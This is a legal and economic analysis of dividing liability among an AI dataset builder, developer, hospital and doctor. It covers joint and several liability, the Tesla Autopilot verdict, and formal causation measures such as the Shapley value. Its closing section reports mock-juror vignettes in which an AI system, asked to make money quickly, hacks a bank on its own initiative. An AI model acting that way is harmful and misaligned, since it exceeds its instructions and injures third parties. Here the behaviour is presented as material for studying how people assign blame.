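### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the hospital is insolvent and has no insurance. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the patient collects $600,000 and loses the hospital's $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one liable defendant, such as the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

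The solvent parties divide the hospital's share in proportion to their own percentages. Those percentages add up to 60%, so each party's final share is its original share divided by 0.6. Lawyers call this division reallocation.

| Party | Finding | Pays under several liability | Bears under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | 10% | $100,000 | $166,667 |
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 | $500,000 |
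| Hospital (insolvent) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Doctor | 20% | $200,000 | $333,333 |
| Patient collects | | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

The argument against joint and several liability is that a party may have to pay for far more than its share of the fault. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (Florida, 1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her car on a theme-park ride. The jury found him 85% at fault, the woman 14% and Disney 1%, but Disney had to pay 86% of her damages.

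Richard Wright, the main proponent of the NESS test, has long defended the rule. The dataset builder's wrong labels were a cause of the whole injury, even if the builder is found 10% responsible. The percentage only compares its responsibility with that of the others. If somebody has to bear the hospital's share, a careless party seems a fairer choice than a patient who did nothing wrong.

After Arizona abolished joint and several liability in most cases from 1988, Myers argued in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona* that several liability only moves the unfairness to the victim. This could often be a problem with AI if many products come from start-ups with few assets. A hospital that buys from a start-up can check its finances and require it to carry insurance, while the patient can do neither. That is a good reason to make the hospital cover an insolvent developer's share, but a weaker reason to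 make a dataset builder cover the share of a hospital it never chose to deal with.

### Thresholds and mixed rules

English law generally imposes joint and several liability for indivisible harm. American states differ so much that the Restatement sets out five alternative systems instead of recommending one.

Many states use a fault threshold to decide who is jointly and severally liable. Minnesota imposes joint and several liability on parties whose fault is greater than 50%, and on those who acted under a common plan or committed an intentional tort, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007). In case 1 no party exceeds 50%, so the patient would collect $600,000. The state's highest court held in *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud* (2014) that Minnesota's reallocation rule cannot increase what a severally liable party owes.

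With a threshold, a small difference in the jury's findings can shift a large sum. Suppose the hospital is still 40% at fault, but the jury finds the developer 50%, the builder 5% and the doctor 5%. The patient collects $600,000. If the jury moves one percentage point from the doctor to the developer, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000, and the developer ends up bearing $910,000 of it. A $400,000 difference that depends on one point is hard to justify, given how widely the judges in *Jackson* differed. The threshold also doesn't help the patient if the party above it is the insolvent one.

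In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and other non-economic harm. If the patient's damages were $600,000 for economic losses and $400,000 for pain, the patient would collect all of the first amount and 60% of the second, for a total of $840,000.

There may be an exception for products. The law firm White and Williams cites *Bostick v. Flex Equipment* (2007), a strict liability case in which a California appeals court held all the defendants in one chain of distribution jointly responsible for all the damages. The firm also notes a later case recognising that courts disagree about this. A dataset builder and a developer might belong to the same chain if the dosing system counts as a product. The hospital and the doctor provided treatment, so it is unclear whether the exception would apply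 if they were also defendants.

Michigan's statute normally makes liability several, but it has an exception for medical malpractice (Michigan Legal Center, *MCL § 600.6304*). If a case includes a malpractice claim against a healthcare provider and the patient was not at fault, every defendant is jointly and severally liable, including those outside medicine. An AI developer in Michigan could therefore owe the full $1,000,000 because the patient also sued the doctor.

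### The victim's own fault

A victim may also have been careless. Under the old common-law rule of contributory negligence, a victim whose own fault helped cause the injury could recover nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still generally follow this rule. Judges elsewhere softened it before legislatures replaced it, most notoriously with the "last clear chance" doctrine, which let a careless victim recover in full if the defendant had the final chance to prevent the accident. Goudkamp and Klar see a trace of this discredited doctrine in the Restatement's advice to consider the timing of each person's conduct. In AI cases, that advice tends to count against the doctor or other user who acts last.

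Most American states now reduce the award by the victim's percentage of fault. Under pure comparative fault, a victim who was 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the damages. Under modified comparative fault, a victim whose share of fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%, recovers nothing.

Suppose the patient in case 1 had been told to report dizziness at once, but waited a day and made the injury worse. A court might be able to separate the harm caused by the delay from the rest. If it cannot, a jury might find the patient 20% at fault, the dataset builder 8%, the developer 24%, the hospital 32% and the doctor 16%. Because the hospital is still insolvent, the amount of damages the patient can collect depends heavily on which rule applies.

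| Rule | Patient collects |
|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 |
| Comparative fault with several liability | $480,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability, and the hospital's share reallocated among everyone at fault, including the patient | $705,882 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $800,000 |

The number of contributors can also affect how much the victim recovers. Wisconsin compares the victim's fault with each defendant's separately, and the victim recovers nothing from a defendant who was less at fault than the victim. The patient's 20% is more than the builder's 8% and the doctor's 16%, so the patient could recover only from the developer and the insolvent hospital. The developer would owe $240,000. A rule like this works against people injured by long supply chains, because each company's percentage is likely to be smaller when more companies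 share the fault.

Victims who used the AI system themselves are more exposed to these rules than hospital patients are. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms proposes no new principles for contributory negligence. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report that the Taskforce expects much to depend on whether the user was a business and how far the user checked the output. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that mock jurors who could no longer blame an AI system often blamed the victim or the user instead. Under contributory negligence, a victim would lose the whole award if the jury shifted even 1% of the fault to them.

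### Contribution

A defendant who has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others who are liable. The common law long barred such claims, a rule usually traced to *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), but statutes have reversed it. If the developer in case 1 has paid the patient $1,000,000, it can claim $166,667 from the dataset builder and $333,333 from the doctor. If the builder is also insolvent, the developer and the doctor divide the loss 60 to 40, so the developer bears $600,000. Under pure several liability, defendants usually have no contribution claims because none has paid more than its own share.

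Contribution is not always divided by fault. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* explains that the "pro rata" shares in this model law, which many states have adopted at least in part, are equal shares. Under that rule, with the hospital insolvent, the builder, the developer and the doctor would each pay $333,333. The builder would pay twice what it would under reallocation by fault, even though the jury found it only 10% responsible.

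Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, English courts order whatever contribution is just and equitable, considering each party's responsibility for the damage. A party can be ordered to contribute only if it is also liable to the victim for the same damage. This is a serious limit for AI supply chains, because English courts have not settled whether a remote developer or data firm owes the patient a duty of care. If no such duty exists, the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

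### Employers and non-delegable duties

The calculations so far have treated the hospital and the doctor as separate parties. If the hospital employed the doctor, it would be liable for its own 40% and vicariously liable for the doctor's 20%, so a solvent hospital would owe $600,000 even under several liability. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill to abolish joint and several liability, keeps joint liability for vicarious cases. In a state with a 50% threshold, the patient might argue that the hospital's combined 60% makes it liable for the entire loss, and the hospital would answer that only its own 40% counts.

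An employer is not usually vicariously liable for an independent contractor, so vicarious liability does not make a hospital liable for the developer's carelessness. The hospital may still be liable if it has a non-delegable duty, which means it can hire someone else to do the work but remains liable if the contractor does it negligently. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a severe brain injury during a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence. It limited such duties mainly to those owed to vulnerable people in the defendant's care, such as children and patients, who have no control over how the defendant carries out its responsibilities.

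The Taskforce applied this to a National Health Service (NHS) trust, the public body that runs a hospital, that buys a diagnostic AI tool from a developer. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain, the trust could not avoid liability to a patient by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault. It would pay the patient and probably then seek a contribution from the developer under the 1978 Act. On the findings in case 1, a trust that employed the doctor and had paid the whole loss could claim 30% from the developer and 10% from the dataset builder, if both were liable to the patient. The trust would bear the remaining 60%.

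This arrangement helps patients, who can sue an institution they know and leave it to trace the fault. But the example's conclusion may not hold. *Woodland* requires negligence by the contractor, and a tool can have a defect that nobody was careless in creating. It is also debatable whether buying software amounts to delegating part of a patient's care. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's careless preparation of a sample for a genetic test. A diagnostic tool could resemble either the swimming teacher or the laboratory, depending on how much of the diagnosis the hospital leaves to it.

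### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Gardena prosecution did not resolve whether Autopilot's design was also to blame. A civil jury in Miami decided that question for a different crash in August 2025.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The victims' side sued McGee separately and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025). The case against Tesla began with four claims, according to the summary judgment order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims for defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, and the claims for defective design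 and failure to warn went to trial.

There was strong evidence that McGee was at fault. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) emphasised that he was speeding in the dark, had passed a stop sign, and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The judge had ruled that a jury could find the design of Tesla's Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road where the crash happened, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The claimants' experts said that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also relied on Elon Musk's public statements about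 what Tesla's cars would be able to do.

Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 had all of these features and that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. His admission does not prove he was the sole cause, because a crash can have more than one but-for cause. Tesla has a better argument about automatic braking, which might have made no difference because McGee was overriding it with the accelerator, much as sound brakes would not have helped the driver in *Saunders*, who never pressed the brake pedal. But restricting Autopilot to other roads, or warning McGee as soon as he looked away, could have changed his behaviour before he reached the intersection. Whether it would have done so depends on his habits, and the jury evidently thought it would.

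The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was no longer a defendant, but Florida has let juries count the fault of people outside the case since *Fabre v. Marin* (1993). CarPro reports that the jury put the compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so Tesla owed only its 33% of the $129 million, or about $43 million. McGee's share was about $86 million. If he didn't pay all of it, the victims could not collect the rest from Tesla, although the rule that had applied to Disney would have let them.

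The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Tesla's $243 million total is almost twice the victims' entire loss, so the division of fault had little effect on what the company was ordered to pay. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

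Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict punishes the company for adding one safety technology without adding others, and that braking for hazards outside the lane might have caused collisions by making cars stop for no reason. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that also supports Tesla, argues against punitive damages partly on the ground that the driver, McGee, was mainly at fault. This is not very persuasive, because McGee's 67% share of the fault is relative to Tesla's and does not show how bad Tesla's conduct was. WLF's other argument, that Tesla followed industry standards, bears more directly on whether the company deserved punishment.

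The percentages could still affect the punitive award through Florida's cap. Tesla says the cap is three times the compensatory damages after the reduction for McGee's fault, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, well above the award. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

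## Formal measures of each contributor's share

The jurors in *Benavides* did not have to explain why they found McGee 67% responsible rather than 57%. Computer scientists and economists have devised formulas that would calculate such figures from a description of how the harm came about. Two people who apply the same formula to the same description get the same answer, while two juries might disagree. But the answer depends on how the description is written. In case 2 of the dosing error, a small choice in writing it determines whether the hospital or the doctor is a cause.

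### The dosing error in equations

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that show how some variables determine others. In a model of the dosing error, each variable is 1 if something happened and 0 if it did not. *L* stands for the wrong labels, *T* for the missing test, *A* for switching the alert off, *D* for the doctor's failure and *H* for the overdose. The doctor's failure is the unchecked approval in cases 1 and 3, and the habit of dismissing alerts in case 2.

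| Case | Equation for the overdose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *H* = *L* ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *D* | The overdose needs all four failures |
| 2 | *H* = *L* ∧ *T* ∧ (*A* ∨ *D*) | It needs the first two, and either of the last two |
| 3 | *H* = (*L*₁ ∨ *L*₂) ∧ *T* ∧ *A* ∧ *D* | It needs either builder's labels and the other three failures |

In all three cases, every variable was in fact 1. To find out what would have happened if the developer had tested the doses, an expert sets *T* to 0, leaves the other failures unchanged and recalculates *H*. In the but-for test, the expert does this for one failure at a time.

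### The Halpern-Pearl definition of a cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. They published the definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the 2015 version, a fact *X* = *x* is a cause of an outcome *φ* if it meets three conditions:

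1. Both *X* = *x* and *φ* actually happened.
2. If *X* had taken some other value *x*′, while some set *W* of other variables kept their actual values *w*, then *φ* would not have happened. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" is not a cause.

The set *W* can be empty, in which case the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Holding some facts fixed lets the definition handle pre-emption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, because Billy never misses. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

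The 2005 version also lets the variables in *W* take values they did not actually have. To keep this from making almost anything a cause, it requires that the outcome still happen when *X* is back at its actual value, even if only some of the changes to *W* are made and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

Both versions count the wrong labels and the missing test in case 2 as causes, because they are but-for causes. The versions differ over the switched-off alert and the doctor's habit of ignoring alerts. Under the 2005 version, an expert may suppose that the doctor heeded alerts. The overdose then depends on whether the alert was on, so switching it off was a cause. By the same reasoning, the habit was also a cause. The 2015 version does not permit that supposition, because this doctor did not heed alerts. Under this version, neither failure is a cause by itself,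 but the two together are, since changing both would have prevented the overdose, and each is therefore "part of a cause".

Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the newer version. For a court's purposes, then, both the hospital and the doctor probably count as contributors under either version. The newer version also shows that either failure alone was enough.

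### One more variable decides case 2

Now add a variable *R* for "the doctor dismissed an alert about this patient". That happens only if the doctor has the habit and an alert appears, so *R* = *D* ∧ ¬*A*, where ¬ means "not". The overdose happens if the alert was off or the doctor dismissed it:

*H* = *L* ∧ *T* ∧ (*A* ∨ *R*)

No alert appeared, so *R* was actually 0. If *R* stays at 0 and the hospital leaves the alert on, the patient gets the right dose. Switching off the alert is therefore a cause by itself. Changing the doctor's habit makes no difference, whatever else stays fixed, so the habit is not a cause or even part of one. The 2005 version gives the same result. This case has the same structure as the story of the two rocks, with the hospital as Suzy and the doctor as Billy.

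The hospital's lawyer can add a different variable. Let *N* stand for "the doctor looked for a warning and found none", so that *N* = *A* ∧ ¬*D* and *H* = *L* ∧ *T* ∧ (*D* ∨ *N*). This doctor never looked, so *N* was 0. If *N* stays at 0 and the doctor loses the habit, there is no overdose, so in this model the habit is the cause and the disabled alert is not. The Alabama court reasoned the same way about the unused brakes in *Saunders*.

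All three models of case 2 predict an overdose in the same circumstances, so rerunning the system cannot show which one is right. They differ only in how they describe the steps by which a warning works.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because he thinks people should be arguing about which model describes the events better. Lawyers already argue this way. To prove that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and not another's, they show that it entered from the left, and the side of entry is the extra variable that distinguishes the two accounts. In case 2, the corresponding evidence would be how the hospital's software displayed its warnings. But Halpern offers no method for choosing between models, so a judge would still have to decide whether the disabled alert was more like a rock or a brake pedal.

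### Degree of responsibility

These definitions sort facts into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it a but-for cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters scores 1. If the vote was 11–0, five other people would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

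| Party | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 2 with *R* added | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 for each of two |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hospital | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Doctor | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

These scores cannot serve as shares of the loss, because in case 1 they add up to 4. A score of 1/2 also does not mean half the liability. Chockler and Halpern point out that in American tort law a defendant's responsibility does not normally shrink because someone else also caused the injury. They concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

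The third column shows how much the score depends on the model. Adding *R* changes the doctor's score from 1/2 to 0 and the hospital's from 1/2 to 1. The hospital's 1 is open to dispute, because it relies on a situation in which an alert appears and a doctor who always dismisses alerts doesn't dismiss it. If the expert rules out that combination as unreasonable, the hospital's score goes back to 1/2.

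The measure is more informative when there are many contributors. If 20 contractors each supply 1,000 wrong labels and the threshold is 12,000, eight others would have to correct their labels before any one contractor's became critical, so each scores 1/9. Each of the 5,000 workers with three wrong labels scores 1/1,001, because 1,000 others would have to correct theirs first.

Chockler and Halpern's score does not depend on the size of a contribution. They suggest weighting the variables to reflect size, and give the example of a porch that can bear only 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They assign each person a score of 1/2 and say that the heavier load should perhaps count for more. But neither load alone would have collapsed the porch, so both people score 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. The proposed weights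 would not change this, because they matter only when the harm is overdetermined.

### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. To allow for uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

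Suppose that when the hospital in case 2 switched off its alert, it saw a 1% chance that the system would recommend a tenfold dose for a given patient. It thought that 80% of its doctors heeded alerts and that the other 20% dismissed them. If a wrong dose appeared, the missing alert would have a degree of responsibility of 1 with the first kind of doctor and 1/2 with the second. The hospital's degree of blame is

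0.01 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.009

The figure rises to 0.09 if the supplier's reports put the chance of a tenfold dose at 10% and the hospital should have read them. After the overdose, when everyone knows the dose was wrong, it is 0.9. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have relied on each of these states of knowledge: what a person believed, should have believed, and knew afterwards. Negligence law mostly uses what the person should have believed.

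Even when calculated from the right state of knowledge, the degree of blame does not measure carelessness, because it ignores the burden of taking the precaution. The hospital could have left the alert on without any expense or effort. A surgeon who correctly performs a risky operation because the patient would die without it could easily have a higher degree of blame than the hospital.

The degree of blame, when assessed after the event, can also equal the excess share from the discussion of random models. Chockler and Halpern consider a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour catches one, the probability that the spraying caused it is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern suggest that if a cold costs the neighbour $300, the farmer's share of the damage is $100. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would award nothing,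 because 1/3 is less than 1/2.

### Dividing the loss by Shapley value

Economists who want shares that add up to the loss usually turn to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply it to careless parties. For every group *S* of parties, they ask how much harm would have occurred if only the members of *S* had been careless, and call the amount *v*(*S*). A party's marginal contribution to a group is the harm with that party minus the harm without it. The Shapley value averages these contributions over every order in which the *n* parties could join:

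*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers all groups *S* that do not include party *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in the group.

In case 1, no harm occurs until the last of the four parties joins. Each party comes last in a quarter of the 24 possible orders, so each has a 25% share.

In case 2, adding the hospital completes the conditions for harm only if the dataset builder and the developer have already joined and the doctor has not. This happens in two of the 24 orders, so the hospital gets 1/12, as does the doctor. The builder and the developer split the other 20 orders equally and get 5/12 each. In case 3, each builder completes the conditions only if it comes fourth and the other builder comes last, which happens in six of the 120 orders, so each gets 5%.

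| Party | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | $250,000 | $416,667 | $50,000 for each of two |
| Developer | $250,000 | $416,667 | $300,000 |
| Hospital | $250,000 | $83,333 | $300,000 |
| Doctor | $250,000 | $83,333 | $300,000 |

Ferey and Dehez use this method to show that a party can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, which is also the idea behind the NESS test. The but-for test does not distinguish the two, because it measures only a party's marginal contribution to the whole group, which is zero for the hospital in case 2. But the hospital's contribution to the smaller group of builder, developer and hospital is the entire loss. Ferey and Dehez suggest that the resulting shares could be a benchmark for contribution claims once one defendant has paid the victim in full.

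One of their examples has almost the same structure as case 2. A pond becomes lethal to salmon above 75 units of a chemical. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each, so the harm requires firm 1 and at least one of the others. The but-for test would make firm 1 solely liable, although its 50 units alone would not have killed the fish. The Shapley value gives firm 1 two-thirds and the others one-sixth each. Dividing by volume would give 45%, 27% and 27%.

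In another of their examples, a bridge collapses under a train because three people have left weights on it. The first person's weight was enough by itself, and the other two were enough only together. The shares are again two-thirds, one-sixth and one-sixth. So the Shapley value gives the same share to a party that was necessary but not sufficient as to one that was sufficient but not necessary. People who think being able to cause harm alone is worse will find that hard to accept.

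The Shapley value avoids the dispute over *R* and *N* because it depends only on which combinations of failures lead to harm, and these are the same in all three models of case 2. However, it does not account for pre-emption. When fire A burns down a house an hour before fire B arrives, the Shapley value assigns half the loss to whoever started fire B, even though fire B burned nothing. A court would have to exclude fire B on ordinary causal grounds before starting the calculation.

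### Should redundant failures cost less?

The small shares in case 2 have some justification, since neither the disabled alert nor the doctor's habit was a but-for cause.

But the hospital's care would have been useless only because the doctor was also careless. If the doctor had heeded alerts, the harm would have needed three failures, and the hospital would have owed a third of the loss, or $333,333, which is $250,000 more than it owes now. Similarly, a dataset builder that would have owed $250,000 by itself owes only $50,000 if a second builder was just as careless. The two builders together owe $100,000, and the developer, the hospital and the doctor make up the difference, though their conduct has not changed.

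This also weakens the reason to take care. A hospital that knows its doctors ignore alerts can expect to bear less of the liability for switching the alerts off. Ferey and Dehez say they are concerned with measuring contributions after the harm has occurred, not with incentives. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) analyzes incentives, including those under Shapley apportionment.

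A court could avoid the discount by dividing the loss in two stages, first among the failures that the harm required and then among the parties responsible for each failure. In case 2, the harm required wrong labels, a missing test and the failure of the last line of defence. Each would account for a third of the loss, and the hospital and the doctor would split the last third, paying $166,667 each. In case 3, the two builders would share 25%. This seems fairer, because a second wrongdoer would reduce the share of the party whose failure it duplicates without raising anyone else's. However, someone would have to decide which failures belong together, which is easy for two suppliers of the same labels and harder when safeguards overlap only partly.

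### AI agents as contributors

Each share also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose a wrong dose passes through four AI agents, three run by a hospital and one by a pharmacy, and any of the four could have stopped it. The hospital bears 75% of the loss if each agent counts as a party, but 50% if each organisation does. Counting organisations is better for liability, because the agents cannot pay and the hospital could otherwise reduce its share by merging its three agents into one.

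The calculation becomes difficult in larger systems. Thirty parties can form more than a billion possible groups, and an expert might have to estimate the harm for each. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a faster method for losses that spread through a network. It assigns each participant a weight, which is higher for those that appear on many of the paths by which the loss could be cancelled, especially the shorter paths. Participants that suffer losses but cause none get a weight of zero. The weights equal the Shapley value of a related game, and a computer can find them quickly even for a large network. AI agents that pass errors to one another form a similar network, though the paper is not about AI. Someone would still need logs to establish which agent could have stopped which error.

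*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) draws on both traditions, citing Chockler and Halpern as well as Shapley. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) seeks a definition of responsibility that people could apply to an AI system and the system could use when choosing what to do. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and it believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers considers an AI system to have control whenever its program is running correctly. Porter and colleagues would reject this, because they think an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise and so is not a moral agent.

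For the causal condition, Beckers rejects the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition. Suppose A loads a gun for B, who doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner only because B didn't. The definition counts A's loading the gun as part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun. Beckers replaces it with a version of the NESS test that adds a counterfactual check. In case 2, this version agrees with Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition in all three models, so it does not settle the argument between the hospital and the doctor.

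The condition about beliefs is more useful here. Under Beckers's definition, an agent meets it if, as far as the agent knew, another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. The second part covers a member of a firing squad who is certain that the others will shoot. It would also apply to a hospital that disabled an overdose alert while certain that its doctors ignored alerts. Leaving the alert on would not have made an overdose less likely, but it would have kept the hospital from helping to cause one. The hospital therefore can't excuse itself on the grounds that the alert was useless, provided the disabled alert counts as a cause of the overdose.

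Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, based mainly on how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the outcome. Suppose the hospital thought that 80% of its doctors heeded alerts, while the doctor was 95% sure that the alert was on. Given a wrong dose, the hospital would expect its decision to raise the chance of harm from 20% to 100%, and the doctor would expect the habit to raise it from 5% to 100%. The hospital therefore scores 0.8 on this part of the measure and the doctor 0.95. The second part, the increase in the probability of being a cause, is the same for both, and Beckers leaves open how much weight to give it.

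### Do these measures ignore fault?

In case 1, the jury assigned shares ranging from 10% for the dataset builder to 40% for the hospital, while the Shapley value gives each party 25%. The Shapley value is the same whether the hospital switched off the alert to save time or by mistake, and lawyers may reasonably object that a court should consider exactly this difference.

The objection is partly wrong, because the variables already contain a judgement of fault. *T* = 0 means that the developer did what a careful developer would have done, not that the developer never existed. Without that judgement, the results would be absurd. For example, the overdose also required a prescription, so adding a fifth variable for it would assign 20% of the loss, or $200,000, to a family doctor who had prescribed the drug properly.

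Halpern builds such judgements into the definition of a cause by ranking situations by how normal they are. A change counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as what actually happened. Leaving an alert on meets this test, but withholding a drug that the patient needs does not, so the family doctor no longer counts as a cause. What is normal can depend on law and morality as well as on frequency. A seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the forces were extreme. The ranking can also reflect the difference between a stranger who carelessly drops a cigarette in spilled petrol and one who does it maliciously. Halpern admits, though, that a modeller who can choose the ranking freely can rule out almost any cause.

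None of this measures how serious a fault was. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, use a weighted version of the formula to account for that. They argue that it corresponds to the *Restatement*'s two steps, division by cause and then by responsibility. The slow nurse is a good test case because the last $200,000 of the loss required all five parties' failures. Suppose the jury keeps its 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% for the other four and blames the nurse as much as all of them together.

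| Party | Equal weights | Weighted by blame |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset builder | $240,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer | $240,000 | $270,000 |
| Hospital | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Doctor | $240,000 | $180,000 |
| Nurse | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The formula assigns the nurse no share of harm that happened earlier, however blameworthy the nurse was, but it cannot determine the weights. In case 1, which does not include the nurse, the weighted value equals the jury's own percentages, so the formula adds nothing.

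An unweighted measure is most useful where the law sets fault aside. Bruno Deffains, in his introduction to the working-paper edition of Ferey and Dehez's article, explains that in French law, when several people are liable for the same damage and none was at fault, they share it according to the causal role of what each is answerable for, or equally if that is not possible. American courts face the same problem when they compare a strictly liable manufacturer with other defendants. Goudkamp and Klar consider causal strength an empty concept, and case 1 supports their view, since the Shapley value can only divide the loss equally there. In case 2 the Shapley value does distinguish between the parties, but mainly by assigning smaller shares to those whose failures overlapped.

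## How mock jurors and the public divide blame

In an American civil trial, the jury usually sets the percentages of fault. Jurors hear instructions on negligence and causation, but they also rely on the intuitions people use to explain accidents in everyday life. Psychologists study these intuitions by giving people short written stories, called vignettes, and asking who caused the harm. In several recent experiments, one of the parties was an AI system.

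### Why some causes stand out

An accident can have many but-for causes, but people usually call only one or two of them the cause. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier research on this habit, which psychologists call cause selection. In a chain of events, people tend to pick the event closest to the harm. They also favour deliberate human acts over natural events, as Hart and Honoré observed, and acts whose results somebody intended or could foresee. Closeness matters much less if someone earlier in the chain broke a rule and the later person did not.

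These tendencies conflict in case 1 of the dosing error. The doctor was closest to the patient, but the hospital acted more deliberately when it switched off the alert.

Earlier experiments with AI also conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, a healthcare study that found little difference, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision.

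### An AI system that hacked a bank

In five studies, Carro and Lagnado told online participants in the UK and the US that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

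In the first study, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. The blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned intent or foreseeability (26%), the AI's autonomy (20%) and rule-breaking (18%).

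The second study, with about 160 people in three groups, varied how much the user had decided. The fourth and fifth studies each recruited 160 people and either added a developer or split the AI into two parts. The table gives the average causal ratings.

| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
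| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored its own test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
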